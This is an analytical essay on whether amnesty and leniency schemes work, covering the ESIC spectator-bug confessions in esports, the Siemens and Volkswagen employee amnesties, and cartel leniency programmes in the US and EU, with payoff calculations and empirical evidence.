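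Upcomer's *ESIC uncovered 96 instances of CSGO bug exploited in investigation* (2020) reports that 19 people confessed, and the list of bans in Dot Esports' *ESIC suspends 37 coaches following CS:GO spectator bug investigation* shows discounts for 19. The matching counts don't establish that these are the same people, since a discount could reward assistance alone. According to AFK Gaming's *ESIC Bans 37 CS:GO Coaches For Spectator Bug Abuse*, three coaches who received discounts had not confessed, and one who received none had come forward.

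It is harder to establish how many of them confessed before ESIC had identified them. Two coaches got discounts of 40 percent, the rate for confessing before the inquiry opened. Two others got 60 and 85 percent, which the published rates can produce only if the 40 is included. That would mean four early confessions and at most 15 later ones. But this inference is shaky, because one coach's 35 percent discount fits no combination of the rates. Even the coaches who confessed early may have done so after investigators had spotted them.

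### What a confession was worth afterwards

Sergey Bezhanov, a Ukrainian coach, wrote to ESIC on 5 September about games in which he had encountered the bug, and enclosed evidence that he had not exploited it. ESIC replied that it would check and that it hoped he could relax. On 27 September it gave him 12 hours' notice of a ban, which it had shortened by 25 percent, the reduction for a full confession. It cleared him less than three weeks later. He told Dexerto that the investigation of his case began only after the ban (*CSGO coaches break silence on ESIC bug investigation*).

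Anton Georgiev, a Bulgarian coach who did not remember encountering the camera fault, learned of his ten-month ban from the published list. He spent months preparing an appeal and won it in 2021. The recordings could show that a coach's camera had malfunctioned, but not whether he was at his desk or had told his players anything. When evidence is this limited, some innocent people will do better to confess for a reduced penalty than to fight the charge, and a count of confessions will include them.

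The coaches who confessed also faced a penalty that ESIC could not waive. In January 2021 Valve, which publishes the game and is not an ESIC member, barred coaches from its championships, the Majors, according to their penalty points before any discount. Those with six or more points were barred from every future Major. Allan Petersen had helped the investigation, and ESIC had cut his ban from 36 months to 19.8, but his eight points barred him from the Majors permanently. When two other coaches appealed in 2022, a panel ruled that the discounts should also reduce the points. ESIC sent the new figures to Valve, which initially said it would not change its bans.

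Coaches whose cases ESIC had not reached in 2020 sometimes received lighter penalties. Luis Tadeu, whose case involved a more serious version of the fault, hired a lawyer and received a 22-day suspension in 2022. ESIC's commissioner, Ian Smith, later said that coaches affected in only one round would get no ban, according to bo3.gg's *The ESIC representative announced a new wave of bans*. Casper Due had already received 3.75 months, after a discount, for a single round in 2016. Anyone in the game who saw this would hesitate to use the next confession period.

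### Two ways to change the calculation

The ICC had no archive of recordings to search for a fixer's offer, which may be known only to two people, neither of whom wants to talk. But insiders in cricket still had reason to disclose. The ICC waived the entire penalty and promised strict confidence, and the discloser was admitting to silence, which carries less disgrace than cheating. In the earlier inequality, r was zero and c_d was probably small. Someone who feared a five-year ban and saw only a 5 percent chance of discovery would still avoid an expected three months out of the game by disclosing.

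ESIC instead made it riskier to stay silent. Its discounts were modest and it published every name, but each coach knew that somebody was reviewing the old games. This approach needs evidence that already exists and that offenders know about. The ICC's approach needs an offence minor enough to forgive completely, committed by people who can lead investigators to something worse. It would have been much harder to defend offering complete forgiveness to the fixers themselves, the people Malinga had in mind.

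### Judging yield without a known total

The eleven reports don't show whether the window succeeded, because the count depends on both how many people were withholding information and what share of them came forward. If 15 people in Sri Lankan cricket had been withholding information, the ICC heard from most of them, but if 500 had, it heard from about 2 percent. If a second window drew 20 people, the increase could reflect greater trust in the ICC or more corruption.

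In the esports case, the share who confessed depends heavily on who is counted. The 19 confessions equal 51 percent of the 37 coaches banned in September 2020. ESIC believed then that it had probably found the most substantial cases, and it expected to finish with one more report in October. But it was still working in May 2022, when it announced that the recordings implicated another 97 people. According to Rawat (2022), *ESIC Announces Details Of Incoming Ban Wave Over Spectator Bug Abuse*, 47 of them had encountered the original version of the fault and the rest one of two newly discovered versions. The same 19 confessions are 23 percent of the 84 people affected by the original fault, and 14 percent of all 134. The last figure is unfairly low, because one of the new versions appeared automatically for a single round and then corrected itself, so many of those people had little to confess.

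The total number of people in Sri Lankan cricket with something to disclose is unknown, but at least eleven had information they had not given the ICC and found the terms acceptable. What they disclosed matters more than how many came forward, since one player who names an active fixer is more useful than ten who repeat dressing-room gossip. The ICC's claim of new investigations is therefore better evidence of success than the count, though only the ICC has seen the material behind it.

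A count also doesn't show whether the worst offenders stayed away. For ESIC, we can check this roughly by reversing the discounts on its list to work out each coach's original ban. Four coaches faced 18 months or more, and three of them received a discount, so among the coaches ESIC caught in 2020, the most serious offenders were not the most reluctant to cooperate. The ICC would need an independent list of offenders to make the same check.

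Silence is also hard to interpret. Smith expected a flood of evidence that players had known about their coaches' cheating. None came, and he concluded that the players had not needed to know, according to GINX TV's *ESIC finalize verdict on ex-Heroic player niko following HUNDEN bug abuse*. He may be right, but the result would have been the same if players had known and kept quiet.

An authority can estimate the total number of offenders if it can find some without relying on their confessions. Suppose it reviews a random sample of games and finds 40 offenders, ten of whom have already confessed. Then about a quarter of all offenders have probably confessed, and if the authority has 30 confessions altogether, there are roughly 120 offenders. ESIC's first results can't be used this way because it started with the most recent games, not a random sample. Its reviewers could also have used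 confessions to decide where to look, which would make the share who confessed seem higher than it was.

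## Employee amnesties at Siemens and Volkswagen

Unlike the ICC or ESIC, an employer can offer to let an insider keep his job. The German engineering group Siemens made that offer in October 2007 to employees who knew about bribery, and Volkswagen made it in November 2015 to employees who knew how the company had cheated in emissions tests. More than 171 people applied at Siemens, and about 50 came forward at Volkswagen. Neither company could protect these employees from prosecution, and both wanted the evidence partly for their own dealings with prosecutors.

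### Bribery at Siemens

In November 2006 Munich prosecutors raided Siemens offices and employees' homes. Until 1999 German law had allowed companies to bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Siemens agreed to, the company had kept cash desks where employees could withdraw up to €1 million at a time. After the law changed, managers kept paying bribes and disguised them as consultants' fees. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2008), alleged that Siemens had paid at least 4,283 bribes, worth about $1.4 billion, in the six and a half years after it listed its shares in New York in 2001.

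Before the raids, Siemens employees who paid bribes had little to fear from the company. In its summary of the affair, Siemens (2008) acknowledged that it had rarely caught them, and that some managers implicated in crimes had left with the same severance package as an ordinary early retiree. The raids led Siemens to hire Debevoise & Plimpton, an American law firm that had never worked for it, whose investigators electronically searched 82 million documents and analysed 38 million financial transactions.

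The people who made the payments had deliberately kept poor records. Some managers had signed approvals on removable Post-it notes so that they could take their names off the file. Siemens also required two signatures on many payments, which allowed each signatory to claim that he had relied on the other. The investigators therefore needed employees to explain who had approved a payment and who had received it, but in the first year some of those they interviewed lied or withheld information.

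### Amnesty for most, leniency for the rest

Siemens opened its amnesty on 31 October 2007, almost a year after the raids. In a letter quoted in Business Recorder's *Siemens offers to spare whistleblowing managers* (2007), it promised not to dismiss staff or claim compensation from them if they reported violations "completely and honestly" before 31 January 2008. It could still give them a warning or ethical training, transfer them, or change their duties. The amnesty eventually ran until about 29 February.

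Employees had to make truthful and complete disclosures to Debevoise, according to the *Department's Sentencing Memorandum* from the US Department of Justice. Siemens paid for outside lawyers to accompany people to interviews and agreed the interview procedures with employee representatives. Former employees could also apply, but for them the promise covered only damages claims.

The amnesty excluded members of the managing board, the executives in charge of each business group, and the chief executives and finance chiefs of regional companies. Siemens argued that this was fair because people lower down might have acted under pressure from those who made the decisions. The SEC later called the amnesty a programme for lower-level employees, but the exclusions Siemens listed did not rule out managers one level below the executives of a business group. Such managers could have had considerable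 authority over corrupt payments.

On 4 April 2008 Siemens added a leniency programme for people who were too senior for the amnesty or had missed its deadline. The programme gave senior staff a reason to cooperate, but Siemens decided each case individually and did not guarantee that applicants would keep their jobs. A second offer usually carries the risk that people will wait for it, and Siemens limited that risk by making the terms less certain than those of the amnesty.

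### What the disclosers added

Published counts of the employees who came forward differ. The Department of Justice wrote that over 100 employees provided information in connection with the two programmes, while Siemens counted more than 171 applicants. Siemens's general counsel, Peter Solmssen, put the number at about 130 in an interview for KUNC's *Siemens changes its culture* (2012). The Los Angeles Times' *VW offers some employees amnesty for information on cheating* (2015) cites a study that found only about 40 whistleblowers. The counts probably differ partly because some applicants had nothing useful to report.

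The most persuasive evidence that the amnesty worked is that some employees who had lied to Debevoise in earlier interviews told the truth after applying for amnesty. These were the same people describing the same events, so the change cannot be due to a different group of witnesses. But the amnesty may not be the only cause. By then the investigators had also collected more documents, and a Munich court had fined Siemens €201 million over bribery in its telecommunications business, so witnesses had more reason to think they would be caught if they lied.

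How much suspicious money the disclosers helped to trace is less clear. A post on the blog Circle of 13, *Siemens Bribery Scandal Getting Rooted Out From the Inside* (2008), relays a Wall Street Journal report that 110 employees had come forward by March 2008 and that Siemens had identified nearly $2.5 billion in suspicious transactions. But newspapers were already reporting a total above €1.5 billion (about $2.2 billion) when the amnesty opened. In January 2008, while the amnesty was still running, Siemens told shareholders that it had found suspicious payments in six divisions (Trend, *Siemens admits kickbacks in six divisions*, 2008) and gave the total as €1.3 billion.

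These figures suggest that the disclosers helped more to explain the total than to increase it. Solmssen said they had described where the money went and what part they had played. Some of their information also led Debevoise to areas it had not yet investigated. US officials chose people and projects for detailed briefings, which they called "deep dives". The Department of Justice considered the two programmes vital to preparing these briefings. The SEC described the internal investigation and the amnesty together as "essential in gathering facts" about the full extent of the violations.

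All these assessments come from Siemens or from agencies that used its evidence. The Department of Justice was also asking a judge to approve an unusually low fine, so it had a reason to emphasise how much Siemens had helped. Still, the agencies had received the briefings and could judge them.

The amnesty probably did little to end the bribery, because all but $27.5 million of the corrupt payments, about 98 percent by value, came before 15 November 2006, nearly a year before the amnesty opened. The raids and new financial controls are a more plausible explanation. Employees continued to report misconduct internally. 100Reporters' *Siemens Confidential* (2015) found that Siemens had received more than 3,000 new complaints since 2008, while the share of employees it punished for wrongdoing fell from 86 percent just after the settlement to 63 percent in 2012. The rise in complaints is as hard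 to interpret as the ICC's count of reports, and the fall in punishments could reflect less serious cases.

### How it counted in the US settlement

Siemens settled with the American and Munich authorities in December 2008. Under the US sentencing guidelines, the fine range was calculated by multiplying a base amount by a factor that depended on the company's culpability. Siemens' base amount was $843.5 million, which combined the corrupt payments with profits from contracts obtained through kickbacks in Iraq. Its factor was between 1.6 and 3.2, which gave a range of $1.35 billion to $2.70 billion. Siemens and prosecutors agreed on a fine of $448.5 million, about a third of the minimum.

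The amnesty was one of many reasons for the reduction. The Department of Justice listed it under "exceptional cooperation", along with the internal investigation and the preservation of evidence. It also credited Siemens for helping to investigate others, for replacing nearly all its top leaders, and for fines it was paying elsewhere. The department did not value these factors separately, so nobody can work out how much the employees' disclosures saved the company.

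Siemens had told US authorities about the bribery only after the raids, so the guidelines took just two points off its culpability score. The Department thought this reduction too small for the help it had received and went far below the guideline range. Siemens also paid $350 million to the SEC and €395 million to the Munich prosecutors, on top of the earlier €201 million. Its outside investigators had cost €553 million by October 2008, an expense the company considered justified by the outcome and the speed of the settlement.

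### What Siemens could not promise

The amnesty did not bind prosecutors in Germany or the United States. Siemens promised only to tell the authorities about an employee's cooperation if they investigated him. Debevoise was briefing the US authorities on the company's behalf, so an employee who confessed to the firm's lawyers could be giving prosecutors information about his own crime.

The cost comparison from the first section shows when an employee should accept such a limited promise. Suppose dismissal and a damages claim would cost him €300,000, a criminal case would cost him €500,000, and discovery would bring both. If he sees a 20 percent chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of €160,000. The amnesty removes only the first €300,000, so he should confess only if he thinks the chance that this will lead to a criminal case is below 32 percent. If he sees a 60 percent chance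 of discovery, the expected cost of silence rises to €480,000, and he should confess unless he thinks the chance of prosecution is above 96 percent. An employer's amnesty is therefore much more attractive once an investigation is well advanced and discovery is more likely.

Solmssen said that Siemens did not punish people who told the whole story, and that those who stayed silent and were later caught lost their jobs and then faced prosecution. His account does not cover how prosecutors treated those who disclosed. When Siemens declared the programmes a success in December 2008, the Munich authorities were still investigating former board members and employees, and expected those cases to take a long time. Siemens, which had settled its own case, said it could not influence them.

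### Volkswagen's eighteen days

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. The software was in 11 million vehicles. In early November the company also admitted understating the carbon dioxide emissions of about 800,000 cars, a problem that an internal whistleblower had uncovered.

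Employees were reluctant to talk to the investigators looking into the software. On 12 November Herbert Diess, the head of the Volkswagen car brand, wrote to staff offering not to dismiss them or claim damages if they came forward by 30 November. The company could still transfer them or change their duties. Diess warned that the company could not protect anyone from criminal charges, but promised to tell the authorities about their cooperation, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Volkswagen, offering amnesty, asks workers to come forward on emissions cheating* (2015).

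Volkswagen's offer covered only employees under collective bargaining agreements. Daily Kanban's *Volkswagen institutes short-lived witness protection program with no real protection* (2015) put the highest monthly salary under those agreements at €5,528 in Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state. Better-paid specialists were therefore ineligible even if they managed nobody, and Volkswagen had no second programme for them. Like Siemens, Volkswagen excluded the people who ran its businesses, but its pay limit also excluded experts who might have known who had asked for the software and how it worked.

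Unnamed Volkswagen employees told Daily Kanban, a trade blog, that the promise not to dismiss anyone was worth little. They said the company rarely fired people and usually punished them by transferring them to a distant plant or a job with nothing to do. Volkswagen had reserved the right to transfer employees who came forward. German labour law also made dismissal difficult, as Bloomberg's *VW Dismissed ‘Wrong Guy’ in Diesel Scandal, Says Fired Engineer* (2018) explains. When Commerzbank fired four employees in 2016 at the request of a New York regulator, all four sued and won their jobs back. The promise not to seek damages may have mattered more to an engineer who had helped cause a loss of billions of euros.

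Some employees also distrusted the people who would receive their information. According to Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, Group Internal Audit conducted one part of the inquiry and passed its findings to the American law firm Jones Day. Daily Kanban's contacts regarded internal audit as the company's police and thought having to cooperate with it was perhaps the biggest obstacle.

A Volkswagen spokesman told AFP after the deadline that around 50 employees had taken part, according to Business Recorder. That figure is hard to compare with Siemens' 171, because Siemens left its amnesty open for four months and accepted latecomers, and its bribery had involved several large businesses and many countries. The Volkswagen software came mainly from one engine development department, so 50 people could have been a large share of those with useful information.

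### What Volkswagen's witnesses supplied

The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung gave the clearest public account of what insiders told the investigators, summarised in Carrier Management (2016). People in engine development had discussed the software openly since 2006. They felt under pressure from the managing board to find a cheap way to meet American emissions limits, and chose to cheat rather than admit they could not find one. They were reassured because they believed regulators could not detect the software with the usual tests.

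One of the witnesses had taken part in the deception himself. In 2011, four years before the scandal broke, he had warned a senior manager outside the department, who did nothing. After it broke, he gave evidence to the company's investigators. Despite his earlier warning, prosecutors in Braunschweig were also investigating him, and Volkswagen could not prevent that. Carrier Management does not say whether he came forward under the amnesty, so his evidence may not have resulted from it.

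His account also contradicted Volkswagen's public position that only a small circle had known. He and others described an open secret. Investigators could examine the software to find out what it did, but they needed witnesses to learn how many people knew and why they had kept quiet.

### Whose interests the amnesties served

Critics say companies use such programmes to trade amnesty for evidence that helps their own settlements, and to pass the blame to individuals. The charge about settlements is well supported. Siemens itself listed the smaller fine and faster conclusion among the benefits of its cooperation, and its employees received none of that credit. When Volkswagen made its offer, it was eager to show prosecutors in Detroit and Washington that it was cooperating, according to a Reuters report carried by Just Auto.

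A company seeking a smaller fine has reason to prefer evidence that implicates some people over evidence that implicates others, though this does not make the evidence false. Siemens and Volkswagen differed in this respect. Siemens had replaced its chief executive and most other leaders, so the new management had less to lose if disclosures implicated the old one. The Los Angeles Times reports that the employees who came forward extended the scandal into upper management. The supervisory board later authorised the company to pursue claims against former members of the managing board.

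On 10 December, ten days after the deadline, Volkswagen's chairman announced that there was no evidence against members of either board. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company still blamed a small number of people for instigating the cheating, although Jones Day had not finished its investigation. An employee with evidence against a board member could reasonably have doubted that the company wanted to hear it.

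Clean Energy Wire's *Key witnesses severely incriminate VW's top management* (2017) relays a newspaper report that two former employees later gave evidence directly to US authorities. They accused the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and Diess, who had signed the amnesty letter, of learning about the manipulation in July 2015 and failing to tell regulators. These accusations were not findings, but they illustrate the difficulty of asking employees to report to a company whose leaders may be suspects.

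Defenders of the programmes reply that junior staff know many of the facts and, without an amnesty, have every reason to hide them. This is convincing for both companies. Deceiving regulators about an engine required engineers and technicians, as BBC News' *Volkswagen sets emissions scandal amnesty deadline* (2015) pointed out, and disguising a bribe required people to draw up invoices and move money. Without an amnesty, these employees risked dismissal and a claim for damages if they told the truth. Volkswagen employees also had little encouragement to use the company's ordinary channels. Holger Spengler, a mechanic, had reported fraud to his superiors and the audit department for years, and lost his job in 2003 after he contacted shareholders and the supervisory board, according to DW's *Whistleblowers in business*.

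The need for junior witnesses justifies protecting them, but not withholding an offer from everyone above a pay grade. The former head of diesel-engine development, whom Bloomberg names only as Joern K., earned up to €492,000 a year, so he could not have used the amnesty. Volkswagen suspended him in November 2015 and dismissed him in August 2018. His lawyer maintained that he had cooperated fully with the company and the US authorities, and that nothing in the prosecutors' files incriminated him. Volkswagen had not yet given the court its reasons, and its labour representatives supported the dismissal. Whatever the merits of his case, other senior staff had little reason to think cooperation would save their jobs.

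Blame fell on senior as well as junior employees. In May 2025 a Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen executives of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Two received prison sentences and two suspended ones, and the verdicts were still open to appeal. All four saw themselves as scapegoats, according to Automobilwoche. Their complaint is partly self-serving, but it is also consistent with Volkswagen having cleared its boards before its investigators had finished.

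## Leniency for members of price-fixing cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Prosecutors can offer its members protection from prosecution, whereas Siemens and Volkswagen could only promise employees that they would keep their jobs. In the United States, the first member to report the cartel can escape criminal charges altogether, and so can its cooperating staff. Of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's competition database, 61 now have a leniency programme for cartels, and many authorities depend on theirs. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) describes a 2017 survey in which authorities in Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand traced roughly half of their cartel cases to leniency applications. For the European Union the share was 80 percent.

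### Why cartel members report each other

Each member of a cartel holds evidence that could convict the others. Only the first firm to report gets full immunity, so a firm deciding whether to wait has to guess whether another member will report first.

Suppose firms A and B fix prices. A convicted firm pays a fine of $100 million, the first to report pays nothing, and the authority has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the cartel unaided. If both firms rush to report, each has an even chance of arriving first. These are the fines they can expect:

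| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $100m, B: $0 |
| A reports | A: $0, B: $100m | A: $50m, B: $50m |

Whatever B does, A pays less by reporting, and the same is true of B. So both report and expect to pay $50 million each, although staying silent together would have cost them only $10 million each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table leaves out the cartel's profits. Suppose that continuing the cartel is worth $30 million to each firm, and that a report from either firm ends it. If both stay silent, each now expects to come out $20 million ahead, so a firm that trusts its partner to stay silent has no reason to report. A firm should report only if it thinks there is more than about a 29 percent chance that its partner will report.

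That changes if the cartel collapses, because the firms then have no profits to protect and the original table applies. It also changes if the authority opens an investigation and the chance of discovery rises to 50 percent, because the expected fine of $50 million then exceeds the profits. On this reasoning, leniency should mostly bring in members of cartels that have already collapsed or are under investigation. Its effect on healthy cartels depends on how much their members distrust each other.

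### The American programme of 1978 and its revision

The US Department of Justice has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978. Under the original policy, a firm could not qualify once an investigation had begun. Prosecutors decided each request at their discretion, so a lawyer could not tell a client what to expect in return for confessing. Bill Baer, who later ran the department's Antitrust Division, said that prosecutors had never applied the programme, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable* (2024).

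In August 1993 the department rewrote the policy. The first firm to report now received immunity automatically if no investigation had begun, and could still obtain it on stricter conditions if one had. Automatic immunity also covered directors, officers and employees who cooperated. Connor (2018) regards the combination of corporate and individual immunity as the key change. The executives who decide whether a company should confess may themselves face prison, and Baer recalled that senior executives were the ones most interested in the new programme.

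The rate of applications then rose twenty-fold, according to an official's figure that Lapenta cites. Some applications must have been made before the change for the rate to rise twenty-fold, so Baer's "never" is presumably a slight exaggeration. The new terms may not account for all of the increase, because the department was also prosecuting cartels more aggressively at the time.

### An application step by step

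The current procedure appears in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors.

1. The company's lawyers find signs of price-fixing and ask the Antitrust Division for a marker, which is a place in the queue that the applicant holds while it gathers evidence. They must identify the company, describe the conduct in general terms, and name the product or industry precisely enough for officials to check whether leniency is still available.

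2. If it is, the Division grants the marker, and nobody else can obtain one for the same conspiracy. The company completes its internal investigation and hands over what it finds.

3. Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The company must confess as a company, keep cooperating, and do its best to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme.

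4. The Division checks the company's claims and issues a final letter, normally after it has finished prosecuting the other members.

A marker lets a company report a suspected cartel and keep its place as the first applicant while it investigates. Without one, a company that investigated properly before reporting could lose that place to a rival.

The terms depend on when a company reports. It gets Type A leniency if no investigation has begun and the Division has not heard about the cartel from anyone else. All its current staff who cooperate are then safe from prosecution. A company that reports later can get Type B leniency if the Division does not yet have enough evidence to convict it and considers leniency fair to the other members, but the Division then decides whether to protect the staff. Managers who took part therefore have a personal reason to press for an early report, because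 they may still be prosecuted if the company waits, even if the company itself gets leniency.

Individuals can also apply for leniency on their own behalf before an investigation begins. An employee who expects his company to delay can report the cartel himself, so a company seeking leniency has to try to report before its own staff or its rivals do.

### Three versions of the European rules

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, adopted its first leniency rules in 1996 and revised them in 2002 and 2006. It fines companies and does not prosecute individuals, so its rules deal mainly with the size of the fine.

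| | 1996 | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, before an investigation | 75 to 100% off the fine | Full immunity | Full immunity |
| First firm, after an inspection | 50 to 75% off | Full immunity if its evidence proves the cartel and no other firm already has immunity | As in 2002 |
| Later firms | 10 to 50% off | 30 to 50%, then 20 to 30%, then up to 20% off | As in 2002 |
| Firms that cannot get immunity | Those that coerced others, instigated the cartel or played a determining role | Those that coerced others | As in 2002 |
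| Marker | No | No | At the Commission's discretion |

The European Commission's 1996 rules shared a weakness with the American policy of 1978, since a firm could not know in advance whether it would escape the whole fine. Motta and Polo argued, before the results could be judged, that the rules might still make enforcement more effective. The 2002 revision guaranteed full immunity to the first firm that qualified. In 2006 the Commission added the marker and a procedure for spoken confessions, which leave fewer documents for customers to demand when they sue for damages.

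In Europe, the second firm to come forward can still have its fine cut by up to half. This gives the Commission a second witness but weakens the incentive to apply first. Firms have still applied for immunity. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations had started with an immunity applicant.

### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

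A rise in discovered cartels could mean better detection or more price-fixing. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, dealt with this ambiguity by looking at how the number of discoveries changed over time. He used every indictment and similar charge that the Department of Justice brought against cartels from 1985 to 2005.

To illustrate the method, suppose 100 cartels are active and 20 new ones form each year. Each year the authority finds 10 percent of the active cartels, and another 10 percent fall apart unnoticed. It therefore discovers ten a year, and the total stays at 100. If leniency doubles the detection rate, discoveries jump to 20 in the first year and then decline as fewer cartels remain. If 20 new cartels still form each year, discoveries settle at about 13 a year. They return to ten only if the number of new cartels drops to 15 a year.

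Miller found this kind of spike after 1993, followed by a quick return to the earlier level. The result held when he allowed for the economy and the Antitrust Division's budget and fines. He concluded that leniency had improved detection and probably also deterred firms from forming cartels.

The evidence for better detection is stronger than the evidence for deterrence. In the example, discoveries would also return to ten a year if the detection rate fell back to 10 percent and 100 cartels were still operating. That could happen if prosecutors became busy with leniency cases and stopped looking for other cartels. Miller's conclusion also relies on the discovered cartels being reasonably representative of the hidden ones.

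The European evidence is less favourable. Brenner studied the 1996 rules in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (2009), using 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003 (the sample size is from *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism*, 2014). He found that leniency gave the authorities better information and shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no sign that it destabilised cartels. His data end soon after the Commission began to guarantee immunity in 2002, so the contrast with Miller may reflect weak rules in Europe rather than a weakness in leniency itself.

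Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researchers see every agreement. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, working paper 2008, journal article 2012) reports an experiment in which participants in Stockholm and Rome set prices as competing firms under different rules. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices charged by those that formed. Participants used the fines to punish partners who broke the agreement, even at a cost to themselves, and this threat kept cartels stable.

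In an experiment, leniency deterred more cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. Participants seemed to expect a long period of low prices after a betrayal, so they avoided betraying each other. When the researchers paid participants to report cartels, participants did so systematically and prices finally fell.

A follow-up by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, varied the fine and the chance of discovery. With leniency in place, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them by itself, because participants feared that the others would report them. This is the best direct evidence for the race to report, but it comes from people who stood to lose modest sums to near-strangers. Cartel managers may have known each other for decades and may face prison. The results also differed between the two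 cities, which the researchers thought might reflect culture.

### The fall in applications after 2015

The number of leniency applications fell by 65 percent across 51 jurisdictions from 2015 to 2021, by Lapenta's count, and by 58 percent in OECD member countries. Applications had already fallen by 42 percent before the pandemic. Of the jurisdictions that had received applications and reported data for the whole period, 82 percent had fewer in 2021 than in 2015.

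The OECD's later figures, which exclude the United States, show a partial recovery. The last column below combines the yearly changes into an index.

| Year | Change in applications | Index (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

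Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). Applications fell 20 percent in 2024, to a little over 300 if the later figures cover the same authorities. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports 26 decided cases involving immunity or leniency in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. These decisions are a poor guide to current behaviour because they follow applications by some years.

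These totals include firms that apply after the first, so one cartel can produce several applications. They also depend heavily on a few countries. Since 2015 only six OECD members had received more than 100 applications, while 70 percent had received fewer than 50. Many applications may also have been of little use. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division from 2021 to 2024, told the OECD roundtable that firms were using them as insurance policies and often cooperated poorly.

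### Damages, paperwork and the duty to report promptly

Private damages claims are the most common explanation for the fall. An authority can waive its own fine, but customers who overpaid can still sue. The firm that confessed is often the easiest to sue because it seldom appeals, so the finding against it becomes final first.

In the earlier example, suppose the cartel has collapsed and each firm would owe its customers $40 million if the truth came out. A firm that reports is certain to pay this. If both stay silent, each expects to pay $14 million, a tenth of the $140 million in fine and damages. Reporting was previously the better choice whatever the partner did, but now it is better only if a firm thinks there is more than about a 34 percent chance that its partner will report.

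American law awards customers three times their loss, or $120 million here. If the reporting firm had to pay that too, the threshold would rise to 66 percent. Under a 2004 law, a leniency recipient pays only the actual loss if it helps the customers with their case (Clifford Chance, 2022). This cuts the threshold to 17 percent, because the partner who loses the race still owes triple. In practice the relief has been less reliable. Baer said it gave customers' lawyers leverage over applicants, and that they increasingly refused to settle.

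The evidence on timing is mixed. Lapenta examined nine EU countries that had recently made damages claims easier. Applications then declined in most of them, but in some the decline had started earlier, and in others applications later recovered. Applications fell similarly in the United States, where the damages rules had not recently changed. Lapenta also describes an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021) in which applications fell when customers could sue, but not by a statistically significant amount. Damages probably discourage some applicants, but they do not easily explain why applications nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, when the EU's damages rules were still in force.

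Another possible cause of the decline in applications is the cost of filing in many countries. A member of an international cartel may need immunity from a dozen authorities, each with its own forms and deadlines, and being the first to apply in one country does not guarantee being first in another. Baer thought that American officials had at first oversold leniency abroad, and that the spread of programmes then made it more complicated and expensive for companies. Business at OECD, which represents employers, also blames inconsistent rules. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, however, only 17 percent of practitioners and 13 percent of regulators named administrative burden and the demands of cooperation as the main reason for the decline. The cost of filing in many countries is also a poor explanation for the fall in reports of purely domestic cartels, which require only one application.

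In April 2022 the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division began requiring companies seeking leniency to report promptly after discovering a violation, a change announced in *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*. The rule was meant to stop companies from discovering a cartel and waiting to report it because they judged that nobody else was likely to, which they could previously do. Manish Kumar, a senior Division official, told the OECD roundtable that the rule still left companies time to investigate internally and that early experience was positive.

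The rule cannot have caused a decline that began seven years earlier. JD Supra reports that American applications had already been falling for several years, and that the Division revised its policy partly to reverse the decline. It is unclear whether the rule worsened the decline in the United States, because the OECD's series leaves out American applications. The rule could encourage or discourage applications. A firm that has just discovered a cartel has less time to hesitate, but one that has already waited too long may conclude that it no longer qualifies and has nothing to gain by confessing.

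The explanation that best fits the payoff table is that leniency cases are cheaper to bring, so an authority that receives many of them may stop looking for cartels in other ways, which lowers the chance that a silent firm will be discovered. Baer and Kanter both believed this had happened. Lapenta cites theoretical work by Harrington and Chang showing that a leniency programme can even increase the number of cartels if it draws enough staff away from other investigations. The pandemic provided a crude test. Surprise inspections outside the United States fell by 64 percent in 2020 and leniency applications by 46 percent, and both later recovered. The pandemic also disrupted much else, but this pattern is what one would expect if firms confess mainly because they fear discovery.

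Earlier prosecutions could also explain some of the decline, if they left fewer cartels to report. Lapenta doubts this because studies in Europe and the United States suggest that the share of cartels that escape detection has stayed high and fairly stable.

### Dead cartels and ringleaders

Critics say that leniency mostly rewards firms for reporting cartels that were ending anyway, and in Europe they have good evidence. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* (Stephan, 2009) found that the 1996 rules had largely failed to bring in members of active cartels. Most leniency cases followed or coincided with an American investigation. Where only the EU was involved, every cartel but one had failed before anyone reported it. *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied long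 after their cartel had collapsed. In the United States, Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimated that 80 to 90 percent of applications came after the Department of Justice had opened an investigation.

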